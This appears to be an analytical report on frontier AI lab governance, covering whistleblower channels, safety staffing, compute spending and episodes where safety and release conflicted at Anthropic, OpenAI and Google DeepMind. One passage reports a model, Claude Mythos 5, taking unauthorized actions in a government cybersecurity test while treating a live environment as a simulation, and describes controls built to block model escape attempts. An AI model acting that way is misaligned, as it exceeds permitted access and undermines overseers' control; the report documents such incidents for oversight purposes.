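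If the company then dismissed Nadia, she would have to show that her report probably contributed to the dismissal. The company would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. A court could protect her temporarily during the case and, if she won, make the company pay her legal fees. The state's fine for retaliation is at most $10,000 per violation, which is trivial for these companies, so the threat of a lawsuit deters them more.

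The California rules don't cover contractors, who often do safety testing, or employees whose contracts fall under another jurisdiction's law. That matters most at Google DeepMind, which has its headquarters in London. Staff there depend mainly on British whistleblower law.

The European Union's whistleblower directive protects more kinds of people, including former employees, job applicants, contractors and shareholders, if they report breaches of EU law. Drew noted in *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* that the EU's AI Act also specifically requires whistleblower protections. According to OpenAI's (2026) summary for its own staff, the directive can even protect someone who goes to the press, for example if the company or a regulator failed to act in time, or if the person reasonably believes that the public is in imminent danger. SB 53 gives a tester in San Francisco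 no such right.

An employee can face retaliation for an internal report even when the law protects it. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, advises employees to see an independent lawyer before raising a serious concern. AIWI's *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) cites research in which people who had reported internally brought over 90% of the corporate retaliation cases under federal whistleblower laws. That may be partly because most people complain internally first, so the figure doesn't measure how risky each route is. Reporting anonymously may not protect Nadia much, since only a few people would know that the test was missing.

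### Anthropic: a separate channel for breaches of its safety policy

Anthropic has a policy for reporting breaches of the RSP. It released the current version to staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. Anthropic said this version added reporting channels and a way to ask informally whether something might break the rules. AIWI reviewed an earlier version and found that it covered only the RSP, and that Anthropic handled other misconduct under unpublished policies. Staff could report anonymously through NAVEX, an outside service.

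Section 4 of the RSP, in version 3.4 of July 2026, sets out what this process must include. Nadia can send her complaint to the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) or to at least one executive who does not report to the RSO. Anthropic promises to investigate promptly, correct any breach it confirms and keep a record. The policy doesn't name an investigator, but "receiving and addressing" such reports is one of the RSO's duties, so the RSO or someone on their staff probably carries out most investigations.

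The RSO may also have approved Heron's launch. If Nadia complains about the RSO's own conduct, at least one board member must receive her report. This is the clearest rule at any of the three companies for a complaint about the person in charge of safety. The RSP has no matching rule for complaints about the chief executive. If he had told the testers to skip the test, Nadia's report could go to the RSO or another executive, both of whom presumably work for him.

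The board receives a quarterly update on all reports of possible breaches, including those that Anthropic could not substantiate. If Anthropic confirms a breach involving "a material safety risk", it must tell the board promptly, and it may tell the public. Anthropic makes no similar promise to inform the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the directors.

Nadia might have trouble showing that anyone broke the RSP. Since its February 2026 rewrite, the policy has had no fixed list of tests that every model must pass before launch. The next Risk Report only has to document the tests Anthropic ran. A missing test would clearly matter if Anthropic had said it was complete. Otherwise the RSO, who interprets the policy, could decide that the omission was allowed. Breaking the RSP is also not automatically illegal, because Anthropic keeps its California framework separate.

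A change in July 2026 made it harder for some employees to spot such a problem. Anthropic used to guarantee everyone with regular clearance access to the full Risk Reports, but since version 3.4 it has guaranteed access for at least 200 employees instead. Anthropic explained that some information was important to the risk assessment but too sensitive to share so widely, especially as the company grew.

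Restricting who can read the full text is a reasonable security measure, but Anthropic also relies on these readers as a check. It notes that employees with the full text can object if they think the public version leaves out too much. Two hundred readers should be enough to notice a false statement, provided they include the people who ran the tests. Anthropic doesn't explain in the policy how it chooses the readers.

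### OpenAI: a review by the Compliance team

OpenAI published a three-page reporting policy in October 2024 and replaced it with a 13-page one on 12 January 2026. AIWI considered the new version the most comprehensive at any frontier AI company. It applies to employees, contractors and interns, and covers concerns about OpenAI's technology as well as misconduct by its staff.

How an employee words a complaint could determine how OpenAI handles it. OpenAI lists failure to follow its Preparedness Framework as an "AI Safety Concern", and an intentional violation of a company policy on safe testing as "Misconduct". An employee who writes that the team ran out of time for a required test has probably raised a safety concern. If the employee writes that a manager knowingly skipped the test, they have also alleged misconduct.

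OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report of misconduct within two business days. It then checks for conflicts of interest and assigns an investigator, who collects documents and interviews the people involved. The employee who made the report should get an update within 30 days unless there are extenuating circumstances. If the allegation is serious, OpenAI may tell the board's Audit Committee.

A safety concern goes to OpenAI's Compliance team, which consults experts on the subject. The process has no set deadlines, and OpenAI writes that it "is not considered a formal investigation". Compliance aims to find out whether the right people are making the decision with enough information. So if the executive in charge of the launch knew that the test was missing and chose to go ahead, Compliance could close the case without asking whether that choice was safe.

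Compliance can also pass the concern to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), to top executives or to the Safety and Security Committee (SSC), which can halt a release. That makes OpenAI's process potentially very powerful, but Nadia cannot use that power herself. AIWI found no direct route to the SSC in the policy and no way for an employee to appeal the outcome.

A few months earlier, OpenAI had said in a survey by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risks, that whistleblowers could report to a board member or board committee (*Indicator Whistleblowing policies*, 2025). The January policy doesn't list either as a place to take a complaint, although its list for misconduct gives only examples. An employee who read the policy would probably not learn that she could write to a director.

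Nadia can report anonymously through the Integrity Line, a hotline OpenAI introduced in April 2024. The Compliance team can exchange messages with her there without learning who she is. OpenAI has no special procedure for a complaint about the head of safety or the chair of the SAG. It checks for conflicts of interest in misconduct cases, but in a safety review the experts Compliance consults might work for the person Nadia is complaining about.

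AIWI pointed out that OpenAI's policy omits several things that SB 53 requires, including monthly updates, quarterly reports to directors and a yearly notice to staff about their rights. OpenAI may do all of these anyway, and it has to follow the law whatever its policy contains. But an employee who knew only the policy would expect less than the law entitles her to. OpenAI goes further than SB 53 requires by opening its anonymous channel to all staff rather than only to covered employees.

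OpenAI uses its Frontier Governance Framework to comply with SB 53, and the framework includes tests before deployment. If OpenAI skipped one of these tests, Nadia would have a stronger case that it broke the law than she would at Anthropic, and she could take that case to California's attorney general.

### Google DeepMind: Google's general channels

Google DeepMind had not published a whistleblowing policy by late January 2026, according to AIWI, so Nadia would have to rely on Google's company-wide Code of Conduct. In a copy from December 2025, Google tells employees to contact their manager, human resources, the Ethics & Business Integrity team or the Alphabet Helpline. The helpline also accepts reports from contractors and temporary staff. Alphabet warns that it cannot contact people who report anonymously, so if Nadia did, she would have to check back for questions.

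An employee who suspects misconduct by the chief executive, a direct report of the chief executive, or a senior vice-president may write anonymously to the Audit Committee of Alphabet's board. This lets the employee bypass management, and OpenAI's policy has no equivalent. It would probably cover a complaint about Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, but might not cover one about the leaders of the division's safety councils, who presumably report to Hassabis, unless they were also senior vice-presidents.

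The code covers misconduct in general, from harassment to conflicts of interest, so helpline staff might not know whether the missing biology test was a formality or the main evidence that Heron was safe. Google DeepMind told the Future of Life Institute that its policies also cover breaches of its safety framework and safety concerns where no rule was broken. It also appears to have said that AI experts work within the reporting function, that employees get a final answer within 90 days, and that they can go to the leadership or to regulators if the company misses a deadline. As described, these terms would be better than those Nadia would get at OpenAI, but the policies are internal, so outsiders cannot check them.

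### A right to report is not a right to stop a launch

The table compares the legal minimum with what each company has published. The California column applies to covered employees.

| | California law (SB 53) | Anthropic (July 2026) | OpenAI (January 2026) | Google (December 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who receives the complaint | An anonymous internal channel | RSO, or an executive who doesn't report to the RSO | Compliance | Manager, human resources, ethics team or helpline |
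| When the employee hears back | Every month | No fixed deadline | No deadline for safety concerns; 30 days for misconduct | No deadline found in the code |
| When directors hear | Every quarter | Every quarter; promptly if confirmed and material | If Compliance or investigators escalate it | If an employee writes to the Audit Committee about a top executive |
| Complaint about the safety officer | No duty to share it with an accused officer or director | A board member must be among the recipients | No special procedure | Audit Committee, only if the officer is senior enough |

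Anthropic's quarterly updates to its board mostly repeat what SB 53 already requires. Anthropic goes beyond the law with a prompt warning about serious breaches, a director who receives complaints about the RSO, and a channel for reporting RSP breaches that may be legal. OpenAI's main addition is a review process for safety concerns that don't involve a broken rule.

In their answers to a Future of Life Institute survey, all three companies said that the people who handle reports can investigate senior management and hire outside experts without anyone's approval. AIWI could not tell from OpenAI's policy how independent the company's Compliance team was of its legal department and executives.

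None of these arrangements would delay Heron automatically. No company promises to hold back a model while it looks into a complaint. Under SB 53, a court can protect Nadia from retaliation, but the whistleblower rules don't let her ask the court to block the launch. The attorney general has no clear mandate to step in unless the company has broken a law. With two days left, a monthly update or a quarterly report to directors would come too late.

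Nadia's best hope is that the first person to read her complaint has some authority over the launch. Anthropic has an advantage because the RSO both receives complaints and approves "relevant" releases. An RSO who had not known about the missing test could withhold approval the same day. If the RSO did know, this dual role would work against Nadia, and she would need the other executive or a director to act quickly. At OpenAI, the Compliance team would have to persuade an executive or alert the SSC. At Google DeepMind, the complaint would have to reach the Launch Review forum, and Google has not published a route there from the helpline.

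### What employees may say in public

If the internal channels failed, Nadia might want to speak publicly. Two kinds of contract term could stop her. A non-disparagement clause is a promise not to criticize the company, and a confidentiality clause is a promise not to reveal its private information.

OpenAI's exit agreements caused a scandal in May 2024. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Reporting Culture Whistleblowing Track Record* (2025) describes public disputes over non-disparagement terms and "clawback" clauses, which let a company take back shares an employee has already earned. Under such a clause, an employee whose savings are mostly in company stock can lose much of them by criticizing the company. According to AIWI, OpenAI then dropped non-disparagement terms from future contracts and released former employees from existing ones, except where both sides had promised not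 to criticize each other.

In June, AI company insiders publicly called for better whistleblower protection. OpenAI replied that it already had an anonymous hotline, according to Axios' *OpenAI insiders' call* (2024), but the hotline did not help employees who wanted to warn people outside the company. In July, whistleblowers complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that OpenAI's agreements could have penalized staff for going to federal regulators. They also claimed that the agreements made workers give up their right to government whistleblower rewards, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Whistleblowers*.

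Anthropic, though founded with a focus on safety, had also used non-disparagement terms. According to AIWI, the company removed them from its standard agreements and said it would not enforce existing ones against people who raised safety concerns.

SB 53 now bars frontier developers from using contracts to prevent covered employees from making protected reports to the attorney general, federal authorities or their superiors. The law doesn't give these employees a right to speak to journalists, so a company's own terms still matter when an employee wants to criticize it publicly.

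Anthropic makes the broadest promise. In version 3.4 of the RSP, it commits not to impose non-disparagement terms that could discourage current or former employees from publicly raising safety concerns. Any non-disparagement clause must leave them free to raise those concerns and to reveal that the clause exists. In the 2025 survey, Anthropic also said it had no confidentiality clauses that could deter people from disclosing safety concerns, but the RSP promise covers only non-disparagement. Anthropic's board can also change the RSP, so a former employee is safer with a contract that never contained a non-disparagement clause.

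OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses could restrict some public disclosures but not reports to regulators or within the company. It said it used non-disparagement clauses only in specific cases where both sides had agreed to them. Google DeepMind said its clauses restricted only public disclosure. At either company, Nadia could probably tell a regulator which test was missing, but telling a newspaper might break her contract.

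## How much of each lab's staff works on safety

Safety staffing at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind cannot be compared directly, because the best-known figures measure different things. Anthropic has announced how many people it moved into safety work in 2026. A former OpenAI researcher estimated the size of one group of safety staff there in 2024. Google DeepMind's safety researchers published their team's growth rate but not its size. Any percentage also depends heavily on which jobs count as safety work and which employees are included in the total.

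### Anthropic: more than 100 people moved in November 2026

Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on 30 September 2026, up from roughly 940 at the end of 2024, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), which took the numbers from the company's share-sale filing. The 5,300 total includes salespeople and lawyers as well as researchers.

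Anthropic has grown so fast that claims about its safety staff soon become outdated, and a percentage is useful only with its date. A safety team of 100 at the end of 2024 would have needed about 564 people by September 2026 to remain the same share of the company.

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei said that Anthropic was delaying the training of its next model and moving more than 100 technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported that they came from the teams for pretraining (the long first stage, in which a model learns from huge amounts of data), reinforcement learning (which then improves the model by rewarding good results) and inference (running the finished model). Anthropic had already moved "dozens" of people from the same teams in the preceding months.

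The group of 100 people is 1.9% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees. The company grew by an average of about 200 people a month between the end of 2024 and September 2026, so it normally adds 100 employees in two weeks. But new recruits are a poor substitute for people who already know how Claude is built. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* that the group included several of the company's most senior leaders in capabilities work, which aims to make models more powerful. A pretraining lead probably knows better than most safety researchers where a training run could go wrong.

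The announcement gives the number of people who moved to safety work but not the number already doing it, so the total size of Anthropic's safety staff can't be calculated from it. The transfer would have doubled a group of 100 but enlarged a group of 1,000 by a tenth.

It's also unclear how many of the 100 went to each kind of work. *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic's internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) says they would join Anthropic's "safety team", which sounds like a single department. Rojas' list of four kinds of work is more precise. Most people would not call someone who now protects Anthropic's servers from hackers an alignment researcher.

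Rojas reported that the earlier group had moved "for the indefinite future" but did not say how long the larger group's transfer would last. If its members return to their old teams when pretraining starts in January, they will have worked on safety for a couple of months.

*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) shared the announcement on LessWrong, a forum where many AI safety researchers write. One commenter asked whether Anthropic had already finished pretraining one set of models and would have spent the next weeks on later stages of training anyway. If so, the pretraining staff would have been less busy, and Anthropic would have given up less by lending them out. The inclusion of the other two teams counts against this suspicion, because a company turning to the later stages would need its reinforcement learning staff more than usual. Another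 commenter considered the move one of several sacrifices Anthropic had made.

### OpenAI: an estimate by a former researcher

Daniel Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, told Fortune in August 2024 that departures had cut the number of people working on AGI safety there from about 30 to about 16. He was counting people concerned with the long-term dangers of very capable AI, so his figures left out many of the staff who kept ChatGPT from giving harmful answers.

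OpenAI had roughly 770 employees in November 2023. Thirty people would have been about 4% of them and 16 about 2%, though the share in August 2024 was probably lower because OpenAI was growing. Kokotajlo was a critic of the company, and he had left by then, so he must have relied partly on former colleagues for the later number. But the group was small and he had worked among them, so a large error in the earlier number seems unlikely.

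His estimate predates OpenAI's July 2026 reorganization, which placed its safety teams under a research executive. The reorganization changed whom people report to, which doesn't by itself change how many work on safety.

A before-and-after count of the Preparedness team, which OpenAI denies having disbanded in July, could therefore mislead in either direction. Suppose the team had 40 members and OpenAI spread them over three groups. The count would fall from 40 to zero even though the same people were still doing the same tests. If OpenAI instead kept the team's name but gave its members other tasks, the count would stay at 40 even though they had stopped doing those tests. Tracking the individual staff members and asking each what they spend most of their time on would give a more accurate count.

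### Google DeepMind: growth without a total

*AGI Safety and Alignment at Google DeepMind* (August 2024), by Rohin Shah, Seb Farquhar and Anca Dragan, reports that their team grew by 39% in 2023 and by another 37% so far in 2024. The team had therefore nearly doubled in less than two years (1.39 × 1.37 = 1.90). These rates don't show what share of Google DeepMind's staff worked on the team.

The team worked on alignment research and tests for dangerous abilities. The growth rates exclude a separate group that trained the current Gemini models to behave safely. Anthropic's Alignment team does both kinds of work, so even exact numbers for the two teams would not be comparable.

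Google DeepMind's total staff is also hard to define. If, hypothetically, it had 200 safety researchers among 6,000 employees and Alphabet had 190,000 employees, the safety share would be 3.3% of Google DeepMind or 0.1% of Alphabet. The Alphabet figure is unfair to Google DeepMind because most Alphabet employees don't work on frontier models. The Google DeepMind figure may also be unfair, because Google has security engineers and misuse specialists outside the division, and some of them presumably protect Gemini along with Google's other products. Anthropic has to employ such people itself, so its total includes them.

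It is probably best to count only the staff who work on alignment and risk evaluation, which Google DeepMind does itself, as a share of the division's own staff. Including misuse prevention or security would require knowing how much time staff elsewhere in Google spend on Gemini.

The table lists the dated claims.

| Company | Source and date of claim | Figure | Who it counts | Total to divide by |
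|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Amodei, November 2026 | More than 100 moved, after "dozens" earlier | Technical staff moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards | About 5,300 employees in September 2026 |
| OpenAI | Kokotajlo, August 2024 | About 30, falling to about 16 | Staff working on AGI safety | Roughly 770 employees in November 2023 |
| Google DeepMind | Shah, Farquhar and Dragan, August 2024 | Growth of 39% in 2023 and 37% in part of 2024 | AGI alignment and frontier safety team | None given |

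### One company with three safety shares

The share of Anthropic's 5,300 staff who work on safety depends heavily on how safety work is defined. Suppose, for illustration, that 250 people work on alignment and risk evaluation, 200 on misuse prevention, and 350 on security and policy. These team sizes are assumed and are not estimates of Anthropic's real teams.

| Who counts as safety staff | Assumed number | Share of 5,300 |
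|---|---|---|
| Alignment and risk evaluation | 250 | 4.7% |
| Those plus misuse prevention | 450 | 8.5% |
| Those plus security and policy | 800 | 15.1% |

An executive could truthfully say that 15% of the company works on safety, while a critic put the share at under 5%. The executive could also give safety staff as a share of technical staff only. If Anthropic had 2,500 technical staff (also an assumed figure), the 250 people in alignment and risk evaluation would make up 10% of them.

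The November transfer would raise the share in the first row from 4.7% to 6.6% if all 100 people joined alignment, but would not change it if they all joined security. Under the widest definition, the share would rise to 17% either way.

Even the narrowest of these definitions counts some ordinary product work as safety. Anthropic's web page for its Alignment team describes testing and oversight, but also giving Claude an ideal "persona". Customers like an assistant with a pleasant and honest character, so a company might pay for that work even if it had no interest in catastrophic risks.

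Misuse prevention is also partly commercial. Fried (2026) reported in *Inside Anthropic's massive — and wild — IPO prospectus* that 5% to 7% of Anthropic's revenue in the first nine months of 2026 came from customers who were breaking its policies or terms of service. Some outside experts think much of this was distillation, which means asking a model an enormous number of questions and training another model on the answers. An employee who blocks distillation helps keep dangerous abilities from spreading and also protects Anthropic from cheaper competitors, but Anthropic loses the revenue from the customers it blocks.

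Security and policy staff are the hardest to count. Constantin reported that Anthropic had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Some of that work makes it harder to steal a model's weights, the numbers that training produces and that anyone would need to run a copy. Other security work protects payroll data, as at any large company. Policy staff may write the rules for dangerous models or lobby against a tax.

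The middle definition comes closest to counting the people who mainly assess or reduce the risks of the company's models. The narrowest definition is a better test of whether Anthropic's founding focus on safety is reflected in its hiring, because any company with millions of users needs people to deal with misuse and hackers, but it can choose how much to spend on alignment research.

### Computing power and money

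Alignment researchers need computing power to train and test models, and staff counts don't show whether they have enough. The best-known example of a shortage is OpenAI's Superalignment team, which reportedly never got the computing power it expected. In *Introducing Superalignment* (July 2023), OpenAI promised to devote "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to the problem the team was working on.

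The promise was smaller than it sounded, because the 20% applied only to the computing power OpenAI had secured by July 2023. If that was 100 units, the team would get 20, or five a year if OpenAI spread them evenly over four years. If the company used 500 units in the fourth year, it could keep its promise while giving the team 1% of that year's computing power.

OpenAI disbanded the team ten months into the four years. The announcement had set no yearly schedule, so the team's leaders could not point to a missed deadline when they asked for more. It also gave no one outside management the right to enforce the promise. The team would have had more formal authority if, for example, the board had approved a minimum for each year and management had needed the board's consent to go below it.

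EconoTimes reported that Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, nearly three times the $3.152 billion it spent on personnel. These totals don't separate safety from other work, and much of the computing power serves customers.

They still give a sense of scale. If Anthropic had employed 5,300 people throughout those six months, each would have cost about $595,000, including stock. The real average was higher because the company was smaller then, and senior technical staff probably cost even more. So 100 people cost Anthropic at least $59 million for half a year, while 1% of its computing bill was $89 million. Giving safety researchers a few percent more of the company's computing power could therefore cost more than the November transfer. Amodei's announcement, as reported, covered people but not a share of computing power.

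Anthropic has also promised much of its future spending to suppliers. According to Fried, it has $637 billion of computing commitments, with minimum payments due even if it doesn't use the capacity. Giving computing power to safety researchers therefore doesn't necessarily add to Anthropic's expenses, but it leaves less capacity to sell to customers, and that revenue would help cover the payments.

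AI agents, models that carry out tasks on their own, make a count of people even less informative. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that by August 2026, agents in interactive use were working six hours at Anthropic for every hour worked by an employee. Two teams of equal size may now do very different amounts of work. Suppose a safety team and a capabilities team have the same number of researchers. If each safety researcher directed three hours of agent work for every hour of their own, and each capabilities researcher directed nine, the safety team would have half the people but only 29% of the combined working hours (4 out of 14).

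One reason to still count people is that someone has to judge what the agents produce. Wilmers and colleagues concluded that human attention now limits how much Anthropic gets out of its agents. Even a non-technical employee would need half the working week to read everything their agents write. This limit probably affects safety work more than most other work, since a worrying result is easy to overlook in a long report and missing it could have serious consequences. An extra 100 experienced people could help a lot, even though they are few compared with the agents.

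Capabilities work is also getting faster. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, estimated that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and attributed much of the speedup to help from AI, according to ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). A safety team that keeps the same share of staff may then have half as long to study each advance, unless its own work speeds up as much.

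### Why a share of staff is not authority

Few people at Anthropic or OpenAI have formal authority over safety, and hiring more testers would not change that. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) is one person out of 5,300, or 0.02% of the staff. The company's other safety staff have no right to stop a launch, whether they number 250 or 800. At OpenAI, the right to halt a release belongs to a few directors, not to the employees who run the tests.

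The number of safety staff affects their real authority. Aghion and Tirole's model suggests why, since in it a boss who lacks information follows a subordinate who has it. A larger team is more likely to finish its tests before the launch date and to have a clear answer for the chief executive. It can also check a surprising result instead of reporting it with a warning that it may be wrong. A team of five may have to choose between testing for biological risks and testing for cyberattacks, and executives can more easily dismiss a warning based on half the planned tests.

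Adding safety staff helps only if the extra people are free to reach unwelcome conclusions. Fifty researchers who report to the head of the project they are assessing may have less influence than ten who don't. Adding people to a team that writes filters also won't help the team that decides whether the filters are good enough.

The share of staff who work on safety also leaves out people elsewhere in the company who care about it. Amodei writes that many recruits joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice it was known for. If that is true of the engineers who build Claude, they may report a problem that a separate safety team would have missed. This would be a cultural advantage that OpenAI or Google DeepMind could not match just by hiring a larger safety team.

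The November transfer is good evidence of what Anthropic's leadership wanted at the time, because moving senior people off the next model puts the company at a disadvantage when, by Amodei's account, the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But management made that decision, and under the Responsible Scaling Policy it can send the same people back without asking the board or the safety staff. The Responsible Scaling Officer could object but has no written right to keep them.

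## What happened when safety and release conflicted

The formal powers of safety staff matter most when one part of a company wants to release a model and another part thinks it is too dangerous. The public record from 2024 to 2026 contains nine episodes of roughly this kind, five of them at Anthropic. Some involved delays, but there is no clear public evidence that a safety officer's formal powers decided the outcome in any of them.

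### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

For nearly two and a half years, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) contained a promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm until the company's safeguards kept the risk acceptable. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (May 2025) still called this "a public commitment."

GovAI compared the versions of the promise and found that it always had an exception. In 2023, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a bad actor recklessly building AI that was about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024, it could also lower its safeguards if a competitor had passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic said it would then press the American government to act.

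By early 2026 Anthropic's models were close to the threshold of being able to do all the work of an entry-level, remote researcher at the company. Crossing it would have obliged Anthropic to explain how a model might pursue harmful goals of its own and what the company had done to reduce that risk. On 10 February Anthropic concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that confidently ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult". Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the threshold with a higher one and removed the promise to pause.

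Although the timing looks convenient, a complete rewrite must have been under way for some time. Anthropic also published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, even though the old threshold did not yet require it to explain that risk.

Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) propose changes to the policy together before the board votes on them. If Anthropic followed the same procedure in February, Jared Kaplan, the RSO, had to co-propose the rewrite and could have delayed it by declining.

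Holden Karnofsky, who led the work on the new version, defended it in a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026). He expected some readers to be upset that Anthropic was moving away from "binding ourselves to the mast", and pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy. He also argued that rigid promises about a fast-changing field can commit a company to measures that turn out not to help. So the known advice from the people responsible for the policy was to drop the promise, though other safety staff may have disagreed.

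Anthropic's main reason was that the total danger from AI depends on what every developer does. It argued that if it stopped while less careful rivals continued, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose the ability to do useful safety research. Anthropic conceded that "this situation has not yet arisen" but thought it likely enough to prepare for. GovAI reported a second reason. Under the old rules, declaring a threshold crossed could have triggered very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had a motive not to declare it.

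GovAI's two analysts disliked the change at first but later viewed it more positively. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, because breaking an explicit promise would have attracted scrutiny from the public and possibly regulators. A pause would have credibly signaled to the rest of the world that the danger was serious, whereas a report in which Anthropic called the danger unacceptable but still justified the launch would get much less attention. They also worried that other companies would use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

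Those on the other side saw three options for Anthropic when it couldn't meet its own standard. It could have paused and fallen behind, or kept the promise and used the exception, which would have tempted it to argue that each model added little danger. It could also have dropped the promise and explained why. They preferred this third option because they thought an honest statement of what a company will do is better than a promise it won't keep.

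That is a reasonable view of Anthropic's honesty, but it leaves open what could have replaced the promise. GovAI suggested requiring board approval before releasing any model above a certain level of ability. Anthropic could have adopted that rule and still been free to continue when rivals did. Instead, it needs approval from the board and the trust only when the argument about rivals plays a major role.

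This episode cost Anthropic no sales. If anything, it removed a rule that could later have cost the company much of its lead.

Anthropic had previously changed rules around the time they began to constrain it. In October 2024 it disclosed that it had finished a round of tests three days after the three-month deadline, and it lengthened the interval to six months. On 14 May 2025 it narrowed the security standard for its more dangerous models, which no longer required protection against sophisticated insiders in general. Eight days later it applied the standard for the first time, to Claude Opus 4. Anthropic published both changes and gave sensible reasons for the longer interval, including that rushing makes tests worse. Still, a safety officer can't rely on a rule that the company revises when it becomes inconvenient.

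Anthropic clarified in version 3.1 (April 2026) that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Management already had that freedom, and the clarification gives no one else the right to demand a pause.

### Limits on Mythos and a pause in training

Anthropic limited access to its Mythos-class models until June 2026 because they were good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The RSP's thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems and automated research. GovAI noted that the February rewrite had removed even the old references to cyber operations, so Anthropic was not enforcing a cyber threshold in the policy when it held Mythos back. The RSO may have had to approve the decision as a "relevant" one, but the safety staff's advice is not public. Anthropic gave up any revenue it could have earned from other customers in those months.

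In a second episode that summer, Anthropic stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents that came to light in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). In one of them, Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions during a cybersecurity test by the UK government's AI Security Institute. Anthropic said the model showed "motivated reasoning" because it kept treating its surroundings as a simulation after seeing evidence of a live internet connection.

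The RSP did not require a pause after such an incident, and Anthropic attributed the decision to the company without naming the person who made it. Kaplan joined Dario Amodei and more than 1,100 employees of four AI companies in signing an open letter that asked the American government to help build a way to slow AI development if needed. The letter concerned the whole industry, so it does not show what he advised about Anthropic's own training runs.

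Anthropic used the time partly to tighten its controls. It built a system that blocks a model's apparent attempts to escape a test, ends the task and alerts a human. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters. Since April, it had been moving product engineers to security work, about 150 in all. The cost in revenue is unknown. Nolan noted that both Anthropic and OpenAI were trying to look careful without slowing so much that they lost customers.

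Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, told Nolan that the pauses were a good first step but that the industry needed "predictable, verifiable pacing" and "not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Because the pauses were ad hoc, the people who ordered them could end them whenever they wanted, and nobody outside management could have insisted on extending them.

### Anthropic meets its threshold for automated research

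The rewritten policy had its most important test in November 2026, days before Anthropic's shares began trading. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, compared three versions of a paragraph in the company's share-sale filing. On 26 October Anthropic warned investors that it might not notice a significant acceleration in its own development until afterwards. On 2 November it admitted that this had already happened and warned that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for automated AI research. On 10 November it announced that it had met the threshold, citing "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

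This threshold is met if models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. It is also met if AI progress reaches double the rate Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, plausibly in large part because of automation. In that case, progress must also look likely to keep accelerating.

In Anthropic's example of doubling, a company in a normal year triples both the computing power it uses and the efficiency of its methods, making training effectively nine times as large. Two normal years would make it 81 times as large (9 × 9), so a company that achieves that 81-fold increase in one year has doubled its rate of progress.

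On this measure, Anthropic was already close to the threshold in the summer. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, put the acceleration at less than double. According to Zinner, METR, which had access to the unredacted report, calculated that Anthropic's own figures implied a factor of 1.97. In the example, that would mean about 76 instead of 81. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the models of 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe but had plausibly crossed the threshold by then.

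METR also reported that most of the relevant researchers at METR and at Anthropic leaned towards thinking that the models had not crossed the threshold in July. Anthropic's later announcement does not contradict them, because it concerned November and relied on forecasts. There is no sign here of safety staff raising an alarm that management resisted. If anything, the company declared the threshold met sooner than its researchers' view of July would suggest.

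Anthropic wrote in the filing that "we" had made the determination. The RSO is responsible for interpreting the policy, so Kaplan may well have made the determination or taken part in it. The company's lawyers also had a reason to care, since investors can sue over a prospectus that omits bad news. Zinner found no separate announcement in Anthropic's newsroom or on its policy page by 12 November. This suggests, but doesn't prove, that securities law influenced the timing more than the RSP did.

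According to Techkoll's *Anthropic har aktiverat en del av sitt säkerhetsramverk inför börsintroduktionen* (2026), a Swedish summary of a Financial Times story, Anthropic announced on the eve of its stock market debut that it had activated part of the RSP. "Activated" may sound as though something had to stop. Under version 3.4, meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to the following:

- ambitious research projects on security against the world's best-equipped attackers;
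- complete logs of critical AI development work, which AI systems search for threats from both human and AI insiders;
- systematic tests of Claude's behaviour and of the methods for testing it;
- internal attempts to break its safeguards that work better than those of the outsiders it pays to find weaknesses;
- reports on all of this, with at least one independent outside review.

None of these commitments obliges Anthropic to delay a model. The policy's appendix does contain two commitments to delay models that meet this threshold, but they would have applied only if Anthropic had strong evidence that its rivals' models were safe, or clear evidence that it was ahead of them. Evidence of a lead is hard to produce if the leading companies are as close together as Amodei says.

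The announcement therefore had little immediate effect on the business. Anthropic had published the safety document for Claude Mythos 5.2 the day before. In it, the company judged that the model alone did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain". Ten days after the announcement, Anthropic completed a share sale worth about $94 billion. It updated its policy page on 2 December but still listed version 3.4 as current.

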